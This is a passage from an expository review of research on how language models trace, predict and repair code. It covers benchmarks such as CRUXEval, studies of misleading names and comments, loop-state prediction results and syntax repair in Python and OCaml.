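| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, output prediction | 93.5% | 80.0% | 52.8% |
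| CodeLlama, output prediction | 87.0% | 69.2% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, written answers | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| CodeLlama, written answers | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The output-prediction test used 300 Python functions, and the written test had one question on each of 60 of these, 20 each from the Low, Medium and High bands. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 78.3% over all 300 functions, but that figure depends heavily on how many functions are in each band.

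Scores fell less on written answers than on output predictions; for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the drops were 25 and 41 points. A predicted output is wrong if any step is wrong, whereas a model can often answer a written question by recognising a familiar algorithm. The evidence for a drop in written scores is weak, though, because CodeLlama's was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's would not have been either if it had given one more correct answer on a High function.

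The bands also differ in more than complexity. Every Low function came from one of three collections of mostly short problems (HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval), and every High function came from LeetCode or BigCodeBench-Hard, so some of the fall in scores may be due to the source. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 47% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 65% on LeetCode, even though BigCodeBench-Hard had a smaller share of High functions (71% against 80%). Only the Medium band includes all five collections, so comparing sources within it would help separate the effect of source from that of complexity. Length may also explain some of the fall, because longer functions tend to have more branches. The study cites Xie and colleagues, who argue that once code length is held constant, traditional complexity measures may not fully capture what makes code difficult for models.

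Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026; the version of CodeLlama tested dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters. The study is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, but it is a good example of how to report results by difficulty.

### Changing how a program looks but not what it does

A model may also rely on names and comments more than on the code itself. To find out, testers change a program's appearance and leave its behaviour alone. This function does exactly what `total` does:

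```python
def highest(scores, count):
    # Return the largest score
    best = 0
    if False:
        best = max(scores)
    for score in scores:
        if score <= count:
            best += score
    return best
```

The names and the comment suggest a search for the largest value. The line under `if False` is dead code because it never runs. With the scores 4, 9 and 3 and a count of 5, the function returns 7, but a model that relies on the names will predict 9.

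Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 600,010 tasks, in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* They started from 637 Python and 670 Java programs, about 250 lines long on average, and put one of four faults into each: a loop that runs one step too many or too few, a misplaced `return`, a swapped logical operator or a swapped arithmetic operator. Nine models read the faulty programs along with a description of the intended behaviour and had to name the faulty line. When a model found a fault, the researchers added misleading comments, misleading variable names or dead code to that program. In Java they also shuffled the order of the functions. The model then had to find the fault again in a new conversation.

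In 78% of these second tasks, the model missed a fault it had found before. Models found 28.7% of the faults again when the code was changed to include misleading names, 24.6% with misleading comments, 18.5% with dead code and 15.8% with all three.

One example uses a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. GPT-4o found the bug, a loop that stopped too early. After the researchers renamed the main function `howManyQueens`, renamed the board `final_result` and added a comment about counting queens, GPT-4o blamed a correct line instead.

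The 78% probably overstates the effect of appearance, because the second phase includes only faults that a model found once, and some of those finds were lucky. If a model has a 40% chance of finding each fault on any attempt, it will miss 60% of the faults it found when it looks again, even if nothing has changed. The study did not retest models on unchanged programs for comparison. This matters because many first-phase scores were low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 83% of the misplaced returns in Python but only 16% of the loops that ran one step too many or too few.

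The other problem is that the scoring compares line numbers, so a model that understands the fault but miscounts the lines gets no credit. Dead code makes a program longer and moves the fault to a different line. Renaming, which adds no lines, lowered scores the least.

There is still some evidence of a real effect. When the researchers made the same kind of change eight times in a program instead of once, the share of faults found again fell from 43.0% to 27.6% in Python and from 14.8% to 6.7% in Java. Luck in the first phase can't explain that decline, although miscounted lines might explain part of it. A better version of the test would repeat the unchanged programs and ask the model to quote the faulty line.

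### False names do more harm than missing ones

Renaming can take information away or put false information in, and these have different effects. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave small models 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked through in an earlier study. The task was to predict the output. Five of the seven models scored under 25% throughout, so only the two stronger ones are informative:

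| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to these two models, while misleading names lowered their scores by 11 or 12 points. The students' overall scores barely changed. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%, up from 40%), which Le and colleagues take as a sign that experts rely on a program's structure. With 50 students split into three levels of experience, this improvement could also be noise.

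False comments are worse still. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, had 17 models predict the outputs of 1,279 programs before and after various changes. These are the average losses when the models answered directly:

| Change | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout form | 1.6 |
| Meaningless names | 4.6 |
| Dead code and other irrelevant code | 6.5 |
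| Plausible but false hints about the result, in comments | 11.1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | 13.5 |

In this output-prediction test, misleading comments do about twice as much damage as irrelevant code, whereas Haroon and colleagues found dead code more damaging than comments. Predicting an output doesn't require line numbers, so the difference adds to the suspicion that miscounting lines inflated their dead-code result.

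Telling the models to ignore comments barely helped when they answered directly. GPT-4o's score rose from 45.7% to 45.9%. Writing out steps helped more, cutting the average loss caused by comments that misdescribed the code from 24% of the original score to 15%. Lam and colleagues also tested models that reason at length before answering, and the results varied widely. On one set of programs, false hints lowered o3-mini's score at its high reasoning setting from 100% to about 72%, but DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point.

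For someone who wants an explanation, it matters how the model is wrong as well as how far. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in a program with names from an unrelated one. The models they tested, which are also old, often shifted their answers towards what the new names suggested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, wrote a summary that followed the misleading names and contradicted the code. The effect was smaller when nearby code was enough to determine the answer.

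Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, use a scoring method that suits `total` well. They wrote 45 short Python programs, each with one version where a comment or name contradicts the code and another where a small change to the code creates the contradiction. They sorted the answers by whether each followed the code, the comment or name, both, or neither. For `total`, the comment could be "Add up the prices below the limit". With the prices 5 and 3 and a limit of 5, a model that followed the code would answer 8, and one that followed the comment would answer 3.

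The four models in that experiment, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, frequently followed the misleading text. The exact rate is hard to estimate because the researchers kept only programs that had misled at least one of the models. They also point out that either the code or the comment may be wrong. If the programmer meant "below", the comment is correct and `<=` is the bug. The most useful explanation would describe what the code does and mention that the comment contradicts it, and the rubric should reward that.

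Average scores can hide changes of this kind. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), an experiment on checks for chip designs, renaming raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points, but the model also got 19.5% of the items it had previously answered correctly wrong. Testers should therefore count the answers that change from right to wrong after renaming and compare that number with how many change when the original test is repeated.

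### What current models do

The strongest systems still do worse on rewritten code, at least on hard tasks. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had agents look for known security faults in C and C++ projects. They chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, then ran it again on both the original and the rewritten code. On the original code it succeeded 63.3% of the time within the standard budget, a baseline that Haroon and colleagues lacked. Its success rate fell to 45.0% after simple rewrites, such as renaming variables and removing comments, and to 36.8% after changes that developers make in ordinary maintenance, such as moving repeated lines into a helper function.

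When the researchers told the agent which change they had made, its success rose by 25.9 points on the simple rewrites but by only 3.5 on the maintenance changes. So the agent could mostly handle new names once warned. The maintenance changes can spread related code over several functions or files, which gives any reader more to piece together, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily mean the agent read superficially.

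There is less evidence on how misleading names affect current models. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when turning deliberately obscured code back into readable code.

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 255 programs that solve 60 problems in different ways and asked eight models to predict their outputs. Answering directly, Claude 4.5 averaged 89.8% across the different versions, but it was right on every version and every input for only 65.9% of the problems. GPT-5 scored 95.4% and 84.6%. The second measure is severe because one error in about 33 predictions fails the whole problem. Still, a user has only one version of the code, and an average over many versions is a poor guide to a model's accuracy on that one.

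A model can also predict the correct output with wrong reasoning. GPT-5 correctly answered only 19.0% of CoRE's questions about intermediate values when it answered directly, and 64.9% when it wrote out steps. A 7-billion-parameter model in *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) got 85.6% of final answers right but only 63.5% of intermediate values. Testing whether a model can explain a program therefore requires asking for the explanation as well as the output.

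Progress is clearest in judging whether two pieces of code are equivalent. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) found that models misjudged about 41% of cases, or 29% when the prompt gave some general context. *CODEWALK* (Fang, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported 98.8% accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.3% for Kimi K3 on single pairs of Java methods, without tools. The two studies used different programs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but single pairs are now easy for these models.

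Models are less accurate at judging whether two programs are equivalent when the programs are longer. Fang and colleagues linked up to ten methods so that each passed its result to the next, then asked models whether two such chains, which differed in at most one link, were equivalent. With ten links, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.3% and Kimi K3 73.3%. Almost all the errors were on equivalent chains, where accuracy fell from above 97% on single pairs of methods to 46% for one model and 51% for the other. It would have fallen only to about 74% (0.97 multiplied by itself ten times) if the models had judged each link independently with 97% accuracy. As the chains got longer, the models more often reported differences that did not exist. Both models stayed close to perfect at every length on chains that did differ, so a test without equivalent pairs would have missed the problem.

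## Predicting what a loop does, step by step

In Fang and colleagues' long chains of methods, a model had to get every link right. A loop makes a similar demand with much less code, because the same few lines run repeatedly and each pass starts from the values the last one left behind. For `total([4, 9, 3], 5)`, the steps are:

| Pass | `price` | Is `price <= limit`? | `s` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
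| Before the loop | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | No | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 7 |

### What a wrong answer can reveal

If a model answers 16 instead of 7, it has probably added all three prices and ignored the condition. An answer of 4 suggests that it left the loop at the 9 instead of skipping it. Students make similar mistakes. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (Eckert and Kautz, 2026) lists the beliefs that an `if` inside a loop needs no checking and that a false condition ends the program.

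But 4 has other possible explanations. A model that missed the last pass would also answer 4, and so would one that thought `return` was inside the loop. A model that misreads `<=` as `<` still gets the correct 7. The list 4, 5, 7, 3, 1 separates all of these readings:

| How the model reads the loop (limit 5) | Answer for 4, 9, 3 | Answer for 4, 5, 7, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 7 | 13 |
| Ignores the condition | 16 | 20 |
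| Leaves the loop at the first price over the limit | 4 | 9 |
| Misses the last pass | 4 | 12 |
| Returns after the first pass | 4 | 4 |
| Reads `<=` as `<` | 7 | 8 |
| Replaces `s` with each accepted price instead of adding | 3 | 1 |

Eckert and Kautz had the same difficulty with a loop whose correct output contained the numbers 10, 6 and 2. Some students answered 6, 2 and −2, which fits a belief that the loop changes its counter before it runs the body. Others answered 10, 6, 2 and −2. This answer puzzled the researchers until they combined the first belief with a second one, that the first pass runs without any check. A student with only the second belief would have given the correct answer.

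Language models miscalculate more often than they misread loops. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models predict the outputs of 427 programs, then examined the written steps behind the wrong answers. By their count, nearly half of the failures were computation errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8. About 6% were mistakes about which branch to take or when a loop ends. In another 8%, the model followed the steps correctly but misreported the result.

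A single wrong answer is therefore only weak evidence of which mistake the model made. If a model answers 16 for the first list and 20 for the second, it is probably ignoring the condition. Asking for the value of `s` after every pass is better still, because it shows where the error began.

### Where in the run to ask

A test can cover the final output, the state inside the loop or the state after it. For `total([4, 9, 3], 5)`, the final output is 7. `s` is 4 just before the third pass, and after the loop `s` is 7 and `price` is 3.

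The last of these questions adds little here because the function returns `s` straight away. In a longer program, though, later code may hide an error in the state. If the program then printed only whether the total was above 5, a model that wrongly reached 16 would still predict the output correctly.

A question about the state inside a loop also needs to specify the exact point in the loop's execution. "What is `s` at pass 3?" could mean its value before the pass (4) or after it (7), and a model shouldn't lose marks for choosing the meaning the grader didn't intend.

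*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) also tests whether a model can predict which lines run and in what order, and checks whether its answers to a series of increasingly hard questions are consistent with each other.

### Short functions: CRUXEval

Much of the later work on output prediction builds on *CRUXEval*, a benchmark that Gu, Rozière and colleagues released in January 2024. They had the model Code Llama write 102,000 small Python functions, each with several inputs, and ran them to get the correct outputs. They removed functions that needed heavy arithmetic, imported other code or took longer than two seconds. They then drew 800 of the remaining functions at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. A good programmer should be able to work through one in about a minute without notes.

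Each function provides two tasks, output prediction and input prediction. In input prediction, the model gets the result and has to find an input that produces it. If `total` has a limit of 5 and returns 7, the prices could be 4 and 3, or 5 and 2, so the tester has to run the function on the model's answer instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 63% of outputs and 67% of inputs right when it answered directly. When asked to write out its steps first, it got 82% and 75%. The steps probably helped more with outputs because running a program forwards is a step-by-step procedure and finding an input often isn't. A model can also do well in only one direction. In several text-handling tasks in *The Path Not Taken* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted which lines would run but failed the reverse task of finding a valid input.

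In one CRUXEval problem that GPT-4 got wrong, a loop takes the list 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 and appends a copy of the item fourth from the end, then third from the end, then second from the end, then last. Because the list grows with each copy, the positions shift, and the function adds 6, 3, 6, 6. GPT-4 answered 6, 1, 3, 1, which are the last four items of the original list, so it apparently ignored the changes the loop was making.

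CRUXEval is now too easy to separate strong models, as the Code World Model's score of 94.3% suggests.

### Longer runs of real programs

In October 2026, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* extended the task to longer runs and to program state. Its 400 cases come from 371 programs in Python and C++. Of these programs, 340 solve difficult programming-contest problems and 30 are textbook algorithms. The last program, a routine from NetworkX (a Python library for analysing networks), supplies 30 cases with different inputs.

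Each case has four related questions. Here is the main loop of one contest program, condensed and with clearer names:

```python
zeros = ones = answer = 0
for ch in text:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    answer += ones
print(answer)
```

| Question | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | `00110` | 9 |
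| Final output, longer run | `01` repeated 501 times | 251,502 |
| State inside the loop, before pass 502 | The same long input | `answer` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500 |
| State after the loop | The same long input | `answer` is 251,502 and `ones` is 2 |

The longer run has 1,002 passes, but a model can answer without following every pass if it uses the pattern in `ones`. After every even pass, `ones` is 2, and after every odd pass it is one less than the pass number. The first 501 passes therefore add 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 500 = 62,750 on the odd passes and 250 × 2 = 500 on the even ones, for a total of 63,250. The exact checkpoint matters here too, because a model that stops one pass late will answer 63,252 and 2.

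The researchers tested seven settings of four models, with no tools and a fresh session for each question. They obtained the correct answers by running the programs. These are the percentages of correct answers, leaving out 49 of the 11,200 requests that returned no response:

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
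|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimum | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At high reasoning, the four models score within 11 points of each other on the shorter runs, but the gap between the best and the worst grows to 49 points when predicting the state inside the loop. Testing only short runs would make Qwen3.8-27B look nearly as good at tracing programs as GPT-5.6 Sol.

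Formatting explains little of this. The researchers asked for a particular answer format, but accepted a correct answer that broke it if they could extract the answer reliably. Only about one wrong answer in seven broke the format, and many of those were presumably wrong anyway.

The shorter and longer runs use the same program, so the researchers could also compare them in pairs. Across 2,397 pairs from the Python programs, 528 answers changed from correct to wrong on the longer run and 147 changed from wrong to correct. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 12.1 to 20.1 based on resampling whole programs.

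Most of the 147 reversals came from the three settings with reasoning off or at the minimum. At high reasoning, 339 answers changed from correct to wrong and only 26 from wrong to correct. Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off did no worse on the longer runs than on the shorter ones, possibly because it wasn't tracing the programs and some of its correct answers were good guesses at outputs such as 0 or "No".

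The NetworkX routine, network simplex, finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about this routine, and none of the 60 about state. The other six settings got none right. Stricter grading partly explains these scores, but ignoring stray spaces and line breaks around the answers would have added only five correct answers across all the settings. With nearly every score at zero, the models can't be ranked on these questions, and one routine is weak evidence about library code in general. Still, a model that traces contest programs well may be no help with a routine like this one.

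### What reasoning mode changes

The largest differences in the table are between reasoning settings of the same model. High reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 46.2% to 93.0% on the shorter runs, and from 7.8% to 65.5% on the state inside the loop. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from one correct answer in 400 to more than half correct.

A plausible reason is that a model that answers directly has no record of the intermediate steps, whereas one that writes them out can note that `s` is 4 after one pass and use that value on the next. Answering a question about the middle of a long run requires several exact values at once, so recognising the kind of program is rarely enough.

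It is hard to tell how much reasoning each model did, because "high" means different things to different providers and GPT-5.6 Sol's minimum setting may still allow some reasoning. The researchers had no token counts, so they couldn't tell whether some answers failed because the model reached its token limit. They also kept only one response per question, so they don't know how often a second attempt would have given a different answer.

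Writing out steps doesn't help every model or every task. On CRUXEval, it improved GPT-3.5's output prediction but not its input prediction, and it didn't help the smaller Code Llama with either. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests small operations on characters and strings, Qwen3.6-27B with one worked example in the prompt scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. The large gains on loop tracing are therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning will help with a short question about text.

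### Why longer runs are harder

The October benchmark can't establish that models lose track as the steps accumulate, because a longer input may also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. In the contest example, the output grows from one digit to six digits. The state questions also add checkpoint code to the program and require several values in a set format, so a lower score on them doesn't show that state is inherently harder to predict than output.

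The researchers looked for a more direct link between errors and the amount of state a model would have to follow. They added up the size of the program's state at every step:

L = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_T|

Here |S_t| is the size of the state at step t, and T is the number of steps. If a program held three values for 1,000 steps, and each value counted as 1, L would be 3,000. If errors came from tracking too much state, they should become more likely as L grows, even among runs with a similar number of steps.

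Errors did not become more likely as L increased. The analysis covered 8,721 predictions and adjusted for the model setting, the type of question, the collection the program came from, the length of the run and the largest state it reached. Each doubling of L multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.01). A value above 1 would mean that increasing L raised the odds of an error.

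This is weak evidence against the idea, though, because L rises almost in step with the length of the run, so the analysis can hardly separate the two. The researchers also added the analysis only after reviewers had seen the paper. They found no consistent link between errors and cyclomatic complexity, although complexity bands based on that measure had tracked the scores of much older models.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) provides a cleaner test by varying only the number of steps. Each program has five variables, and every line shuffles the values among them. The answer is always five values, while the number of lines ranges from 8 to 128. Both GPT-5 and the Code World Model did worse as the programs got longer, and the Code World Model's accuracy collapsed after 64 steps.

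Rahmani also found where the Code World Model went wrong. The model traces a program by writing each command followed by the new values. In most failures, it wrote a command that wasn't the next one in the program, and every value after that was wrong. It could update the values well enough when Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, getting 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. The paper doesn't include the same check for GPT-5.

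Models may lose count of loop passes in other tasks too. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), models had to find an input that would make a program follow a given path. Most did worse when the path description no longer numbered the passes of each loop. Those without reasoning lost 4 to 11 points on the stricter measure, and most of those with reasoning lost more.

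Accuracy depends on the type of data as well as the number of steps. Rahmani gave the Code World Model five nested operations on numbers, lists and other non-text values, and it made no mistakes in 70 attempts. It got only 25% right when the five nested operations were on text. Rahmani attributes the errors on text to how models split it into tokens. The same characters can be divided differently depending on what surrounds them, so the model may miss a separator. Tests that compare long and short loops should therefore use the same type of data in both.

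Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, control the answer too, by pairing programs that have the same inputs and the same single-digit result. One program uses a loop and the other spells out the same steps line by line. A similar method works for `total`. With a limit of 5, the prices 4, 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 take twice as many passes as 4, 9, 3, but the answer is still 7. The extra passes all skip a price, so they test whether a model can keep track of its place in the loop rather than whether it can keep adding.

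### When running the code settles the question

An obvious objection to all these tests is that a model could just run the program. Gu and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a good code model should understand execution as a strong programmer does. Their reply is about what models should be like, so it won't persuade someone who only wants the right answer.

The objection is often correct. If the program is complete, the input is available, the code is safe to run and the user wants the result, the model should run it. Running the code gives an exact answer and may take less than a second, while even GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 77.0% on the longer runs. To find the values inside the loop, the model can add `print(s)` at the end of each pass and read off 4, 4 and 7.

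Some code, such as a pasted fragment, won't run on its own, and some takes too long. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, mention machine-learning tasks that take up to nine hours to run. They trained a version of the Code World Model to predict the results of its own solutions to contest problems, then use the predictions to correct its mistakes. On one collection of problems, a version trained only to write solutions solved 60.8%. The version trained to predict results solved 63.2% using its predictions and 65.3% using real test results, so prediction gave about half the benefit of running the code.

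The training was essential, because first-attempt success rates fell when Maimon and colleagues put models without it through the same process. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on that collection and 20.1 on another, because it often predicted the outputs wrongly and failed to use the feedback. The trained model also had trouble with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. For code that cannot run, a model's prediction is a useful suggestion about where to look, but someone should check it before relying on it.

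Giving a model the correct value doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 traces with computation errors, redid the faulty calculation in Python and gave the model the result. This fixed 58% of the traces. In the rest, the model failed to use the value properly, had already made another mistake or introduced a new one.

Running `total` with a `print` shows that `s` stays at 4 on the second pass, but a beginner may not see why, so it makes sense to let the computer produce the values and the model explain them. *ALGOGEN* (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to animations that teach algorithms. Language models wrote a program that ran the algorithm and recorded each step, and separate software drew the pictures. A language model judged over 99% of the results algorithmically correct, compared with 87% when the models wrote the animation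 directly.

Running the code is least helpful when the learner has already made a mistake. Suppose a student says that `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` returns 16. Running it shows that the answer is 7, but the student still needs to know what went wrong. A good tutor would work out that 16 is the sum of all three prices and ask what the `if` line does with the 9. A model with tools has to come up with that guess itself before it can test it by running the function without the `if`.

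## Repairing syntax and indentation

When a syntax error keeps a program from starting, the model can't test the code by running it and has to repair it by reading. The repair should make the file parse, make the program do what its author intended, and leave the rest of the code unchanged. A repair can easily meet the first goal and miss one of the others, so testers need to check each separately.

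### One lost indent, three valid programs

Here is `total` rewritten with `continue`, which ends the current pass and moves on to the next price. The line that adds to `s` has lost its indentation:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > limit:
            continue
s += price
    return s
```

Python reports `IndentationError: unexpected indent` and points at `return s`, the line after the damaged one. With `s += price` at the left margin, Python takes the function to be over, and then finds an indented line that belongs to nothing. A model that trusts the message may move `return s` to the margin as well. That satisfies the grammar, but Python still won't run the file, because a `return` has to be inside a function. (Python's `ast.parse` accepts this version and `compile` rejects it, so `compile` is the safer check.)

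The natural repair is to put the missing spaces back, but they could put the line in any of three places:

| Where `s += price` goes | Spaces added | What the line does | `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the `if`, after `continue` | 12 | Never runs | 0 |
| Inside the loop | 8 | Adds each accepted price | 7 |
| After the loop | 4 | Adds the last price once, even if it is over the limit | 3 |

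All three versions parse, and each changes a single line, so a tester who checks only that the file parses and that little has changed would accept any of them. Replacing the whole body with `return sum(p for p in prices if p <= limit)` gives the correct result, 7, but is over-editing because it rewrites code that had nothing wrong with it.

As with a logic error, the scenario therefore has to include the intended behaviour, as a sentence or a test. A test with a single price of 4 is again too weak, because the function returns 4 whether the line is inside the loop or after it. `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` works because the sum of the accepted prices differs from the last price.

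A function called `total` is obviously meant to add things up, so a sensible reader doesn't need any of this for this program. But the intent would be less clear if the line that lost its indentation were `print(s)`. It would show a running total inside the loop and only the final total after it, and a programmer might want either. If the scenario doesn't settle which, the judging rule should accept both placements, as well as an answer that asks which one is intended.

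### Searching the grammar for nearby programs

A tool can also repair syntax by searching for valid programs close to the broken one. Considine (2025), in *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection*, describes a method that finds every such program within a chosen distance. It treats the code as a sequence of tokens, which here means grammatical units such as `for`, a name or a colon. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For a distance of d edits, the candidate repairs are

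{sequences the grammar allows} ∩ {sequences within d edits of the broken program}

One of Considine's small grammars allows only balanced brackets. Under this grammar, the broken sequence `(()` has exactly three candidate repairs at a distance of one edit. Deleting an opening bracket gives `()`, adding a closing bracket at the end gives `(())`, and adding one after the first bracket gives `()()`.

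For a real programming language, both sets are far too large to list and compare. Considine's tool instead represents all the possible edits as a network in which each path spells out one edited version of the program. It works out which grammatical units can fill each stretch of the network, then joins short stretches into longer ones until it has determined whether any complete path is a valid program. This gives a compact description of all the candidates. A fast, simple model picks out the likely ones, and a larger language model ranks the best of those.

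The grammar guarantees that every candidate parses, and the distance limit keeps the changes small. The tool relies on its ranking to pick the repair the programmer intended. On real Python errors that take up to three edits to fix, in programs of up to 80 tokens, it returns repairs in under a second, and its first suggestion is up to five times as precise as those of earlier systems given similar resources.

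The broken version of `total` shows why Considine wants the full set of candidates before any ranking. Python turns changes in indentation into tokens that mark the start and end of a block. Moving `s += price` to just after the loop takes two token edits, moving it into the loop takes three, and moving it into the `if` takes five. The intended repair is the move into the loop, so a tool that returned only the nearest valid program would never suggest it. A limit of three edits includes this repair, but the ranking must place it above the two-edit one.

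A chat model asked for a repair instead writes a new version of the code piece by piece, and nothing forces the result to parse or to stay close to the original. But it can use information that the grammar leaves out, such as the request, the comments and the meaning of the names. If the fault had deleted `price` from `s += price`, the grammar would show only that some value belongs there. Considine's tool fills such gaps with placeholders, while a language model would probably write `price`.

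### Real students' errors in OCaml

In their functional-programming course study, Zhang and colleagues tested repair on 150 programs, of which 50 had a syntax error, 50 a type error and 50 a logic error. The programs came from students in a second-year course at McGill University who agreed to let the researchers log their work. A type error is a mismatch, such as adding a number to text, that OCaml detects before the program runs.

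Each model made five attempts at every program. For syntax and type errors it also saw the compiler's message. For logic errors it saw the assignment's description, but no tests. The researchers graded the repairs on four levels, with a fifth category for answers they could not grade:

- Mastery: a perfect repair.
- Proficient: the code passes the compiler, but the model also made redundant changes, such as adding helper functions or reformatting.
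- Developing: the model found the error but failed to repair it, or introduced a new one.
- Beginning: the model did not find the error or did not repair the program.
- Non-gradable: unchanged code, code in another language, garbage text or no code at all.

These are the shares of answers at the Mastery level:

| Model | Syntax errors | Type errors | Logic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.4% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
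| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.2% | 57.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 43.6% | 37.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 40.8% | 37.6% |

Every model did better on syntax errors than on logic errors, by about 9 points on average. Some of that gap may come from the context, though, because a compiler message usually gives the rough location of the error and an assignment description doesn't.

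The lower grades show what went wrong. On syntax errors, Qwen2.5 7B was at the Developing level in 44.4% of its answers and at the Beginning level in only 2.4%, so it nearly always found the error and often failed to fix it. GPT-4o got no Non-gradable marks on syntax errors but 20.6% on logic errors. That category includes unchanged code, so it may have seen nothing wrong with some of those programs. (Several rows of the logic-error results don't add up to 100%, so the lower grades there are approximate.)

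Unneeded changes lowered the models' scores less than failed repairs did. On syntax errors, 8.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 3.2% of o3-mini's were rated Proficient, meaning they fixed the code but made unneeded changes. If a user only wants the file to compile, these answers also count as successes, and GPT-4o's score rises from 81.2% to 89.6%.

It is less clear how well the grades reflect what the student meant. The rubric marks down some repairs that introduce a new error, but Zhang and colleagues also write that they checked whether the original type of error was gone and did not penalise new ones. By that standard, a repair of `total` that put `s += price` after the loop might earn full marks even though it replaces the syntax error with a logic error.

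Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the share of answers graded Mastery on syntax errors by 4.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues treat these gains as suggestive because the test used only 50 programs. Llama's share of Non-gradable answers also fell by 6.6 points, so the example may have helped it present answers as much as repair code.

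### Correct repairs with the wrong indentation

OCaml doesn't use indentation to decide which lines belong together, so that study can't show how well models handle indentation in languages that do. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, encountered problems with indentation while comparing 13 models on real bugs in Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. The models received a function that parsed but had a bug, and had to return a fixed version.

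All the models did surprisingly badly on Python. The best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fixed 12.5% of the Python bugs on a single attempt, whereas the best result on Java was 22.7%. The researchers examined the Python patches and found that much of the trouble was indentation in the models' code. Most models struggled with it, but the two Gemini models, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash, made far fewer such errors.

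In a second experiment, with 100 bugs per language, Campos and colleagues compared a prompt that had only the faulty function with one that added the failing tests and their error messages. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| Model | Java, function only | Python, function only | Java, with tests | Python, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 5.9% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
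| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4% | 6.7% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 11.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 6.2% | 48.5% | 35.7% |
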